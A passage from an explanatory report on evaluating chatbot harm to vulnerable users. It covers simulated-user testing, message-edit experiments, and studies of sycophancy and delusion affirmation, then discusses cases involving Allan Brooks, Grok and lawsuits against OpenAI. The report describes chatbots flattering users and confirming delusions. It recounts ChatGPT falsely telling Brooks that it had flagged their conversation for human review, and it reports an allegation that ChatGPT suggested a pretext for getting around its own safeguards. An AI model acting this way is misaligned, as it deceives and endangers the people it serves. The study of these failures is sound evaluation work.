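| GPT-4o mini, general persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, detailed persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, general persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

UserLM is a model trained on real users' messages. The other simulators were ordinary assistants instructed to act as a user. These assistants wrote far more than real people, praised the chatbot more, and volunteered more about their relationships, past and plans. A detailed persona made what they disclosed less realistic. A model told to play someone newly diagnosed with diabetes, for instance, probably mentions the diagnosis whether or not a real person would.

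A real person worried about a van they keep seeing might type only "its there again". A simulated one might add that they haven't slept for three nights and that their brother is concerned. A chatbot will more easily recognise the second user as someone who needs help, so it may look safer in the test than it is in real use. Instructing the simulated user to cause failures has the opposite effect, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

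UserLM was closer to real users on most measures, partly because it had trained on one of the two collections that supplied the test conversations. But it used a much narrower vocabulary than real people and didn't reproduce how much their sadness varied by topic. The study covers practical tasks, so it doesn't show how well any simulator imitates someone developing a delusion.

### Why assistants make poor users

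Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, explain these differences by how developers train assistants. A base model learns to predict text by a huge number of different people, so its next message is in effect an average over everyone who might be writing:

probability of a message = sum over possible writers of (probability of that writer, given the conversation so far) × (probability that this writer would send the message)

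The further training that turns a language model into an assistant teaches it to write in one consistent voice. Asking it to play a worried person changes what it writes about but doesn't fully restore the variety its writing lost.

The researchers compared seven open base models with the assistants made from them, using five collections of conversations. If a model is good at imitating human writing, real messages should be about as predictable to it as the messages it generates. The base models came close to this. The assistants' own messages were very predictable to them and human messages were much less so, which suggests that the assistants rarely write the kinds of messages people write.

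Base models sometimes wander off the subject and can lose track of what the user wants in a long conversation, which is a serious drawback when simulating a belief that develops over many turns. Kang and colleagues therefore had a base model draft several possible messages and an assistant choose one without rewriting it. This gave the best overall combination of accuracy and variety in their experiments, but they tested only fairly small models, with at most 24 billion parameters.

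Assistants can also follow a description too closely. Tennenholtz and colleagues extracted descriptions of users' habits of thought from real conversations and had a model score how well messages from simulated and real users matched them. The simulated users scored 0.90, while the real users the descriptions were based on scored 0.72.

Simulated users also exist only in the chat. In one conversation in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, while still messaging ChatGPT. ChatGPT's referral to help appeared to succeed, but the test can't show whether a real person would have made the call.

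### Labels that contain the old chatbot's influence

Training a simulator on real logs makes its style more human but can introduce a different error. In a common method, a language model reads each finished conversation and labels the user, and the simulator learns to write the messages of a user with that label. As with the "easily frustrated" customers described earlier, the label may partly describe what the old chatbot did. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that the simulator then carries the old chatbot's influence into tests of a new one.

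Suppose that 80% of users become convinced that the surveillance is real if the chatbot confirms it, and 20% do if the chatbot replies calmly. The old chatbot gives each reply half the time, so half of its users end up convinced. The simulator learns to play two kinds of user, "ends up convinced" and "ends up unconvinced", and the evaluator uses them in equal numbers, as in the logs. The new chatbot always replies calmly, so only 20% of real users would end up convinced. But half of the simulated users still do, because the simulator was instructed to play them that way.

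The new chatbot therefore appears no better than the old one, even if the simulator reproduces the logs perfectly. Tennenholtz and colleagues use the same probabilities in an example about a shopping assistant, where the simulator fails to show that the rate of successful purchases rose from 50% to 80%.

One experiment tested four shopping assistants that frustrated between 8% and 13% of real customers. Simulated customers labeled "ends frustrated" became frustrated in 75 to 78% of conversations, whichever assistant they talked to. The researchers then replaced the label with an initial mood and a rule for how the customer reacts, such as losing patience after repeated misunderstandings. These impatient customers became frustrated in 39% of conversations with a dry, wordy assistant but only 10% with an empathetic one. Specifying how simulated customers react, rather than how the conversation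 ends, therefore lets a test detect a better assistant.

The errors also grew during a conversation when the simulator was paired with an assistant it had not trained with. The variation in how much customers wrote was 1.8 times as large among simulated customers as among real ones after two turns, and 7.2 times as large after six or more. With a simulator that updated the customer's state at every turn and had access to the assistant's instructions, the variation stayed close to the human level, at 1.07 times.

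Written profiles can have a similar fault if they prescribe how the conversation develops. One SIM-VAIL profile describes a depressed user who gradually makes the chatbot their main emotional support. A real person might take the chatbot's advice and call a friend. The study reduces this problem by scoring the chatbot's replies rather than the user's beliefs, but the simulated user's persistence still affects what the chatbot has to answer.

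The instructions in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* are closer to a rule for how the simulated user should react. The user is trusting and may be led into delusional thinking, but should not be the main instigator. This makes it easier to attribute escalation to the chatbot, although the simulated user opened many of the conversations with a suspicious or grandiose claim.

### How ImpactBench chose its simulator

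Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared simulators before choosing one. Six models each played the user in ten scenarios, and five experts rated how realistic each simulated user was without knowing which model had written the messages. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, at 0.42 standard deviations above the average, and Grok 4.3 came second at 0.04. Blinding the experts was a good precaution, but they belonged to the research team, and they judged whether the behaviour seemed realistic without comparing it statistically with real conversations.

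ImpactBench also reduces the problem of simulated users adapting differently to each model. At fixed turns, the user must pursue a set objective, such as mentioning an approaching deadline, but writes the message to fit the conversation. Every model therefore faces similar pressure at similar moments. Across repeated conversations, pairs of runs differed on whether the user had covered an objective in 6% of cases with these fixed turns and 19% without them.

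The benchmark covers 809 kinds of behaviour in 48,540 conversations with ten models. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for helpful behaviour and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harm. But each model went through each scenario only once, so a poor result in one scenario could be a real weakness or bad luck. Claude Sonnet 5 and the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, were also among the ten models tested. Models scored their own replies leniently in the SIM-VAIL study, so GPT-5.6 Luna's own results may be too favourable.

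### Testing the model or the product

Most simulations, including SIM-VAIL, test the model through its API, without the features a chat product adds, such as safety filters or software that passes sensitive conversations to another model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the API with the chat product, ChatGPT. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns with each version. For the ChatGPT conversations, research assistants pasted in its messages by hand. Human graders recorded every instance of escalation, delusion reinforcement, sycophancy and harmful advice, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. The table gives the average total rating per reply.

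| | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 |

This is another crossed design, with products in place of users. ChatGPT-4o scored 6.5 times as high as ChatGPT-5 through the API, but only 3.3 times as high in the chat product. An evaluator with only the API results would have correctly identified the worse model but overestimated the difference people experienced. ChatGPT-5 scored slightly worse in the product than through the API, but that gap is well within the margin of error because there were so few conversations.

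OpenAI's documentation described the API versions as matching the models in ChatGPT, so the difference probably came from something added around the model, though the experiment can't identify what. The experiment also used temporary chats, which leave out memory, so the product regular users see may differ even more from the API.

The date of a test can also affect its results. When another researcher ran the same 14 opening messages through the API version of ChatGPT-5 in August 2025, the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By early October, helpful behaviour was far more common than harmful. The API name had not changed, so an evaluator who compared an August test of one kind of user with an October test of another could have mistaken an update to the model for an effect of the user.

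### A checklist for a defensible simulation

1. **Choose the comparison before running anything.** Name the models, the kinds of user and the baseline user. Give the baseline user the same request as the vulnerable one, with the same stakes.
2. **Describe the user's starting point and reactions, not the ending.** A profile can specify that someone is suspicious and slow to accept reassurance. It should not specify that they end up convinced, and any labels taken from logs should rely only on what came before the chatbot's first reply.
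3. **Include users who aren't trying to make the model fail.** Report their results separately from those of users with instructions to apply pressure, and give every model the same main challenges at the same turns.
4. **Set the length in advance.** Let conversations continue after a failure, and report results turn by turn. In the chat product, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the start and ChatGPT-5 mostly near the end.
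5. **Run every combination several times.** Publish the score for each one, so that others can recalculate the shares after removing a model or a kind of user.
6. **Use at least two simulators and two judges in every combination.** None of them should be a model under test. If the ranking depends on who plays the user or who scores the replies, report that as a main result.
7. **Compare simulated messages with real ones as a set.** Check their length, feedback and personal details, and how often users change their minds. Do this for the kind of conversation under study, because a simulator that imitates job applicants well may imitate frightened people badly.
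8. **Have people check the judge.** They should not know which model wrote a reply, and their sample should include conversations that the judge considered harmless.
9. **Repeat a sample in the real product.** Record the date, model version, settings, system prompt and memory, and run all the conditions in the same period.
10. **Weight the results by the real user mix before estimating harm in real use.** The grid's plain average is not a harm rate.

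## Changing one message and regenerating the reply

A grid of simulated users can show that a chatbot does badly with suspicious users, but it can't show which message in a conversation led to a particular bad reply. The message edit outlined earlier can. The full procedure is:

1. Find the first reply that a stated rule classes as harmful.
2. Make two copies of the conversation up to that reply.
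3. Change one message in one of the copies, such as the user's latest message.
4. Have the same model write the next reply many times from each copy.
5. Score all the new replies by the same rule and compare the two harm rates.

In the van exchange, one copy could keep the remark that the van is starting to feel deliberate, and the other could leave it out. If the model confirms the surveillance in 40 of 100 replies with the remark and 10 of 100 without it, the remark raised the rate by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19 to 41. With ten replies from each copy, 4 confirmations against 1 would give the same 30-point difference, but chance could easily explain it.

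### Why the unchanged copy needs new replies too

As with replay, a reply chosen for being bad is an unfair baseline, because a new reply to the same message will tend to be milder. If the evaluator compared the original reply with new replies to a calmer message, some of the improvement would have appeared even if the message had stayed the same.

Errors by the judge model make this worse. A reply that deserves a 6 but gets a 7 enters the sample, while one that deserves a 7 but gets a 6 stays out. Generating and scoring new replies from both copies avoids both problems, because nobody has selected the new replies for their scores.

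The unchanged copy also shows how often the original failure occurs. If the model confirms the surveillance in only 2 of 100 new replies to the original message, the failure is rare, and no change to the user's message could lower the rate by more than 2 percentage points.

### SIM-VAIL's two experiments

Weilnhammer and colleagues tried this on conversations from their SIM-VAIL grid. In each one, they found the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour and was followed by at least one more turn. The paper reports 482 conversations in its results and 518 in its methods. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because only two of its conversations qualified.

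In the user-message experiment, a language model rewrote the user message that immediately preceded the bad reply. Its instructions were to keep the same person, tone and realism but put less pressure on the chatbot. The chatbot then answered both versions, and its answers to the rewritten one were much less concerning (T = −38.29).

In the chatbot-message experiment, the language model rewrote the chatbot's bad reply to make it safer. The simulated user then wrote a new message in each copy of the conversation, and the chatbot answered. Its answer was less concerning in the copy with the safer reply (T = −9.33). The researchers continued both copies until each had five chatbot replies after the change. Over those replies, the gap was about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale and did not shrink significantly. At the estimated rate of 0.03 points per turn, the gap would close in about 13 turns,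 but five turns are too few to tell whether it would.

A t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, so it grows with the number of conversations and doesn't give the size of the effect in points. Dividing it by the square root of the number of conversations gives the size in standard deviations, which is about 1.7 for the user-message experiment and 0.4 for the chatbot-message one. These sizes don't directly compare the influence of users and chatbots, because the experiments measured replies at different points. The user-message experiment measured the reply immediately after the change. In the chatbot-message experiment, another user message came in between, from a simulated user still instructed to make the chatbot fail.

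The chatbot wrote only one new reply per copy at each point. That is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of conversations, but not enough to conclude much about any one of them.

The lasting gap fits the evidence from real logs that a chatbot's delusional messages predict more delusional messages from it. A hidden cause could have produced the pattern in the logs, but the researchers ruled one out here by changing the message themselves. The change may still have worked partly through the user, since a simulated user who has just read a calm reply may write a calmer message. An evaluator could measure the direct effect by using identical user messages in both copies of the conversation, although some might no longer fit the replies they follow.

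### Why neither experiment acquits the other party

Suppose a model confirms the surveillance in 60% of its replies to the original message about the van and 5% of its replies to a calmer one. An evaluator might attribute 55 of the 60 points to the user. If a different model confirms it in 4% of its replies to the original message, the evaluator could use the same reasoning to attribute 56 of the 60 points to the first model. The two figures add up to 111 points, more than the 60 being explained, because most of the harmful replies needed both the suspicious message and the first model, so changing either one would have prevented them.

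The user-message experiment therefore doesn't rule out the chatbots' responsibility for harmful outputs. If a model easily goes along with users, evaluators should expect the user's wording to have a large effect on its replies.

The chatbot-message experiment shows that later failures depend partly on the first one, but the chatbot wrote that first bad reply in response to what the user had said, so the experiment doesn't rule out the user's influence either. Developers can still use this result, for example by checking replies for early signs of trouble and rewriting them before the user sees them, as Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest.

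Both experiments also used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so the effects do not apply to conversations in general.

Changing the user's latest message tests only that message's effect. If the user has spent five turns building up the idea of surveillance, a calmer sixth message may barely change the reply, even though the six messages together strongly influenced it. The evaluator can also change each earlier message in turn, but must then regenerate everything that follows.

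### What the judge reads

In the user-message experiment, the judge read the whole conversation before each new reply, although it was told to score only the reply. Replacing the original user message with a calmer one could therefore change the score even if the reply stayed the same. For example, "You're right to trust your instincts" is alarming after a user says they are being watched, but harmless after a user says they are probably just tired. A lower score in the second case is reasonable because the same words do less harm there, but it doesn't show that the chatbot behaved differently.

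To separate the two effects, the judge can score each reply after both versions of the message. Here are some invented scores:

| | Judge reads original message | Judge reads calmer message |
|---|---|---|
| Reply written to original message | 8 | 6 |
| Reply written to calmer message | 5 | 3 |

The ordinary comparison gives a drop of 5 points, from 8 to 3. Of those 5 points, 3 come from the change in the reply and 2 come from what the judge read before the reply.

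The five-turn scores in the chatbot-message experiment are less prone to this problem because the judge received only the latest user message and the reply to it, not the rewritten reply from several turns earlier. The user's messages may still have been calmer in one copy of the conversation than in the other.

Rewriting a message can also change more than the evaluator intends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the safer replies, so one copy of each conversation contained another model's text, and the chatbot may have picked up its style as well as its caution. A good control would be to have Sonnet 4.5 also rephrase the original reply without making it safer. Rewrites of the user's message need a similar control. If rephrasing the message without changing its meaning shifts the harm rate by 10 points, a 12-point shift from a calmer version is weak evidence that calmness made the difference.

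### When a model should change its answer

A model that changes its answer when the user disagrees is not necessarily being sycophantic, because the user may know something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the change that the user's opinion warrants.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is 90% sure of the first. A user who is right about such questions 60% of the time says it is the second. If the first answer is correct, there was a 40% chance that this user would reject it. If the first answer is wrong, there was a 60% chance. The model's confidence in the first answer should now be:

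(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 ÷ 0.42 = 6/7, or about 86%

The user's opinion therefore justifies a drop of about 4 points in the model's confidence. If the model's confidence drops 60 points, to 30%, about 56 of those points are excess. A drop that large would be justified if the user were right about 95% of the time.

Repeating an opinion adds no evidence. A model that treated every repetition as an independent opinion would drop below 50% the sixth time this user said the same thing. This is one way a model could give in to repetition alone, as many did in the experiments described earlier.

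The calculation assumes that the user's mistakes are independent of the model's and that the 60% applies to this question. Neither assumption is certain in a real conversation. The user in the van exchange knows their street better than any model, so a report that the van followed them to work deserves considerable weight, though their feeling that it is there deliberately deserves much less.

Evaluators rarely know how reliable a user is. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by asking models for their own probabilities. A model estimated how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the value the last estimate should have if it is consistent with the others. The researchers then added an opinion to the prompt, attributing it either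 to a named third person or to the user. If the model's answer shifted more when the opinion was the user's, the difference measured deference to the user in particular.

All six models in this comparison shifted further towards the opinion when it was the user's than when it was a third person's. The extra shift multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 1.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. For GPT-4o mini, only about a fifth of the total shift was specific to the user. An evaluator who compared the user's opinion with no opinion would have counted the whole shift as sycophancy. But a prompt that mentions only one person's view may suggest that the user shares it, so the comparison with a third person could understate deference to the user.

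The models' probabilities also differed from what Bayes' rule required when the prompt contained no opinion, typically by 20 to 45 percentage points depending on the model. Some models reacted too little to the evidence, and pressure from the user then happened to move them closer to the right answer. An evaluator who wants to calculate an excess shift should therefore check a model's stated confidence against how often it picks each answer over many runs.

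### Users compared with other sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that giving in to a user's false claim is part of a more general tendency to revise answers using whatever is in the context. They took multiple-choice questions that Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 answered correctly, and added a sentence that supported a wrong answer and attributed it to the user, an acquaintance, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

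The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They followed the user somewhat more often than they followed an acquaintance, so it did matter that the answer came from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

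The researchers then tested whether the models were trying to please the person who would read the answer. They told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect as when the user could see the answer. The models had taken the instruction into account, since they used it correctly in a task where the number of points depended on who would see the reply. The result suggests that the models' tendency to agree with users doesn't depend on whether users will see the answer. Training on people's approval could still have created this tendency, because a habit can persist even when the person it was meant to please isn't there.

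Models that resist users also tend to resist good corrections. In a test where half of the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would make Opus 5 look much better and would not show how often it rejected credible information. Instructing models not to be sycophantic also reduced their agreement with credible sources as well as with users. For every misleading message in a test, an evaluator should therefore include a correct one from a reliable source and count it as a failure if the model rejects it.

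### Agreement and praise inside the model

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the cause inside two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using examples of sycophantic answers, they identified 1,000 of each model's billions of weights that seemed to support sycophancy and set them to zero. On new questions, Llama gave in to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Setting 1,000 similar weights to zero at random made no difference. Performance on most general tests stayed close to the original.

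However, Llama also became worse at accepting corrections. When it had started with a wrong answer and a reliable source gave the right one, its log-odds shifted towards the right answer less than half as much as before. The researchers then selected a new set of 1,000 weights using only examples of models following reliable sources, and about a third of these were also in the first set. Repeating the selection for sycophancy with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so sycophancy and following reliable sources appear to share some of their mechanism, but not all of it.

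Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found more separation between three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim when the model knows the right answer, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) with and without the behaviour and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity as it ran made the behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

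Each behaviour could be changed with little effect on the others. In Qwen3-30B, adding the difference for sycophantic agreement changed how often it occurred by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the model's layers, while the other two behaviours changed by at most about 1 point. The two kinds of agreement looked almost identical in the early layers and separated in the middle layers, which suggests that the model represents that it is agreeing before it represents whether the claim is true.

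These results seem to conflict with the shared weights that Shapira and colleagues found, possibly because the two studies compared different things. A model doesn't need to change its answer to agree with a true claim it already knew, but it does to accept a correction or give in to a false claim. Both kinds of change could therefore depend on the same weights even if the model represents agreement with true and false claims differently. That difference might also partly reflect a general distinction between true and false statements, and Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophancy relates to honesty.

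The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is more consistent. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, removing the weights had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or validation of users' subjective judgements. The main limitation is that Vennemeyer and colleagues used simple facts and arithmetic, and had no realistic test of praise. Even so, an evaluator should score praise and agreement separately when comparing two versions of a message. In the van exchange, a calmer message might stop the model from calling the user perceptive without stopping it from confirming the surveillance.

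### Delusional claims shown in isolation

A model that confirms a delusion may not recognise that the claim is implausible, or it may recognise this and go along with the claim anyway. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) reports small experiments on this question with Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen. Simulated users drew the models into affirming delusional claims over several turns. The models correctly criticised the same claims when shown them outside the conversation, so they had the ability to see the problem but did not use it in the conversation.

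Luthra also tried to correct the models partway through a conversation by telling them to be honest, telling them that their replies had made the user more confident, or asking them to assess their own behaviour. Each intervention made the model push back, but it went back to affirming the claims within a few turns once the user resumed the earlier argument. Telling the model that the user was a senior person had no clear effect, and neither did removing the emotional content.

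These results are preliminary. Luthra ran most of the interventions on Haiku 5.5 alone, and the tests of seniority and emotional content used one model and small samples. The models' self-assessments may not describe what influenced the replies.

Showing a claim in isolation also changes much more than one message. It removes the user, the earlier discussion and the chatbot's own replies, so the loss of any of these could explain why the model is more critical. Luthra suspects that the model is continuing the pattern of its earlier affirming replies, but did not test this. An evaluator could test it by replacing only those replies with neutral ones and regenerating the next reply many times. A second test could make only the user's messages neutral.

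The chatbot-message experiment in SIM-VAIL comes close to the first of these tests. Replacing one bad reply had a small effect that was still detectable five turns later, while the effect of Luthra's corrections faded within a few turns. This may be because SIM-VAIL removed the bad reply from the conversation, whereas Luthra's corrections left the earlier affirmations in place for the model to continue. This is only a guess, since the two projects used different models and measures.

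404 Media reported on tests with simulated signs of delusion in which the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on. So if a model becomes more willing to confirm a delusion over time, an evaluator should treat this as a finding about that model rather than an effect of long conversations on all chatbots.

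## Judging a single disputed conversation

A family in court or a user with a complaint wants to know what caused a particular reply, but most of the methods described so far produce averages over many conversations. Replay and message edits also work on a single conversation, but the investigator needs a complete record and has to rerun each important reply many times.

### Why a population rate does not settle one case

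Suppose Model A's harm rate is twice Model B's with the same users. On average, half of A's harmful conversations would have been harmless with B, but the chance for a particular conversation may be higher or lower. In some, the user may only have hinted at a suspicion, which B almost never confirms, so the chance that the conversation would have been harmless with B is 90%. In an equal number, the user may have argued for hours, and B would have given in almost as often as A, so the chance is 10%. The 50% average doesn't show which group the disputed conversation belongs to.

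A low overall rate doesn't rule out a fault in the model either, because a model that confirms delusions in one conversation in 10,000 may do so nearly every time someone writes the way this user did.

### Steps for the investigator

1. Secure the full record. It should include every message and its time, any replies the user regenerated or deleted, the stored memory as it was on that date, the system prompt, files and search results, and the exact model version and settings.
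2. For each harmful idea, mark who first mentioned it, who first asserted it as fact and who first suggested acting on it. In the van exchange, the user hinted at surveillance, the assistant asserted it, and nobody had yet suggested doing anything.
3. Choose the turning points by a rule, before seeing any reruns. Good candidates are the first reply that asserts the false belief and the last reply before the user acted on it. Have the original model answer each one at least 50 times with its full context restored. If none of the 50 replies is harmful, the true rate could still be about 6%, or the record may lack something that shaped the original reply.
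4. Give the same context to several other models, including the developer's previous one.
5. Soften the user's message without removing any facts, and rerun the original model. Then restore the message and test the system prompt and memory in the same way.
6. Report the rate at each turning point with a range, along with every comparison tried.

### A worked case

Here are invented results for one turning point:

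| | Harmful replies in 50 reruns | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, original message | 34 | 68% |
| Another model, original message | 3 | 6% |
| Original model, neutral message | 5 | 10% |

For each factor, the investigator can calculate the share of harmful replies that depended on it:

share = (rate with the factor − rate without it) ÷ rate with the factor

This is (68 − 6) ÷ 68, or about 91%, for the model and (68 − 10) ÷ 68, or about 85%, for the user's wording.

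The shares add up to 176% because most of the harmful replies needed both the original model and the original wording, as with the message edits described earlier. If this user sent the original message to the original model 100 times, 68 of the replies would be harmful. The other model would have avoided at least 62 of those 68, and the neutral message at least 58, so at least 52 (62 + 58 − 68) count toward both percentages.

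The remaining combination to test is the other model with the neutral message. If it gave one harmful reply in 50 (2%), then 54 of the 66 percentage points between the lowest and highest rates would appear only when the original model received the original wording. This is the joint part, which can't be attributed to the user any more than to the model.

### From shares to chances of causation

A court wants to know whether the disputed reply would have occurred without the model or the wording. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an event would not have happened without a factor, given that both occurred. According to *Causes of Effects* (2021), this idea comes up often in lawsuits, and epidemiologists use it to estimate the chance that an exposure caused a particular case of disease.

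Treating 91% as the probability of necessity assumes that the reruns reproduce the conditions of the original reply, which they won't if a stored note about the user is missing. It also assumes that the other model never gives a harmful reply when the original model would have given a harmless one, a condition called monotonicity. Under monotonicity, the other model's 6 harmful replies all occur when the original model's reply would also be harmful, so it avoids exactly 62 of the original model's 68 harmful replies.

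Monotonicity is impossible to check because nobody can observe both models' replies on the same occasion. If the other model's 6 harmful replies all fell among the other 32 occasions, it would have avoided all 68 harmful replies, and the probability would be 100%. If chance affected the two models independently, the probability would be 94%. So 91% is the minimum if the measured rates are right. For the wording, the minimum is 85%, and the probability with independent chance is 90%.

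The measured rates are uncertain too. With 50 reruns of each kind, the 95% confidence interval is about 73% to 97% for the model's share and about 65% to 94% for the wording's, so the investigator can't conclude that the model mattered more than the wording.

The choice of comparison model can matter more than any of this. If a third model gave 30 harmful replies in 50, the original model's share compared with that model would be only 12%. The family's expert would prefer the first comparison, and the developer's expert would prefer the second. Publishing the results for every model tested, and choosing those models from the ones available at the time, makes it harder for either expert to pick a convenient answer.

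### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

The transcripts of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, are among the most closely studied records of a delusional episode with a chatbot. Nolan (2025) reports in the Chinese edition of *Fortune* that Brooks had no history of mental illness. Over about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. With his permission, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of these conversations from May 2025. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes how ChatGPT also encouraged Brooks to build science-fiction weapons and urged him to report security flaws to government agencies.

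Adler applied automated classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released for studying emotional conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers rated more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement", according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Futurism reported that more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique. These figures show how common the flattery was, but to attribute it to the user or the model, an investigator would need the same scores for the model's replies to other users and for other models' replies to Brooks.

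The *New York Times* ran a small version of the second comparison for its 2025 profile of Brooks. It had Claude Opus 4 and a Gemini model continue his conversation from several points, and both responded much as ChatGPT had. However, Gemini had also helped Brooks escape the delusion, presumably without having received the weeks of earlier messages. The presence or absence of those messages could explain both results, so the test doesn't establish that the choice of model made little difference. The investigator should also swap models at the earliest turning point.

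The failure easiest to attribute to the model came at the end. When Brooks said OpenAI needed to know what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally. Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT claimed to have manually triggered a moderation flag. A few hours later, it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review and can't see whether the company's automatic systems have flagged anything.

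Brooks raised the subject of a report, but he did not steer ChatGPT towards lying about it. If anything, by expressing doubt, he invited an honest answer. The product may also have contributed. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features. An investigator could test this by adding such a list to the context and rerunning these replies. If the false promises disappeared, the missing list would be a cause, along with the model's tendency to invent an answer.

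### Grok and the operator's instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, which implicates both the users and the model. xAI gave a third cause in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, saying that an update late on 7 July had added outdated instructions to the text Grok received. The update was active for 16 hours.

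Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that one of Grok's instructions was to "tell it like it is". Another was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which gave it a reason to answer an extremist post with an extremist reply. xAI says it identified the responsible lines by experimentally removing parts of the instructions. This is a message edit applied to the operator's text instead of the user's.

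Such experiments are good evidence that the instructions were necessary for the posts. They don't support xAI's further claim, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". As in the worked case, most of the harmful replies may have depended on both the instructions and the model. To support its claim, xAI would have to show that other models behaved about as badly under the same instructions, and it reported no such test in its statement.

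The timing is also unclear because another update to Grok was released on 4 July, only three days before the faulty instructions. Lawmakers asked about that update in the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025). They also asked about an episode in May when Grok denied the Holocaust, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to Grok's prompts. An investigator with access to xAI's systems could separate the effects of the two July updates by running Grok with each one alone, with both, and with neither.

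### Lawsuits against OpenAI

Dozens of people are suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to particular conversations. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together a group of these suits in San Francisco, including one by Brooks. There were 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs mostly allege defective design, negligence and wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability.

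The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, filed one of the best-known suits. Tuquero (2025) found in transcripts from the family that Raine first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. His parents allege that OpenAI chose not to block conversations about self-harm, although it had the technology to do so and already blocked requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI attributed the death to Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. It said that he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it.

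Both accounts make claims that the steps above could test. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT had suggested the pretext Raine used to get around its safeguards. If the full record confirms this, the investigator should record that the chatbot introduced the workaround, and rerun the reply that suggested it. How often the chatbot referred Raine to help is relevant to its overall conduct, but doesn't show why other replies were harmful. Reruns could show whether the model often or rarely gives such replies in that context, and whether other models would have given them too.

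Who introduced an idea is also central to newer suits. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted with his 15-year-old son Mathias, after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. He says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. The transcript, unlike the count, can show who used them first. Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, turned his conversations towards religion after a manic episode. He alleges that ChatGPT told him he was Jesus and later claimed to be Jesus itself (Prada (2026), in *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus*). If the logs confirm this, the user introduced the religious theme and the chatbot introduced at least the claim about itself. OpenAI could still argue that illness, not the chatbot's replies, led to Lines's suicide attempt.

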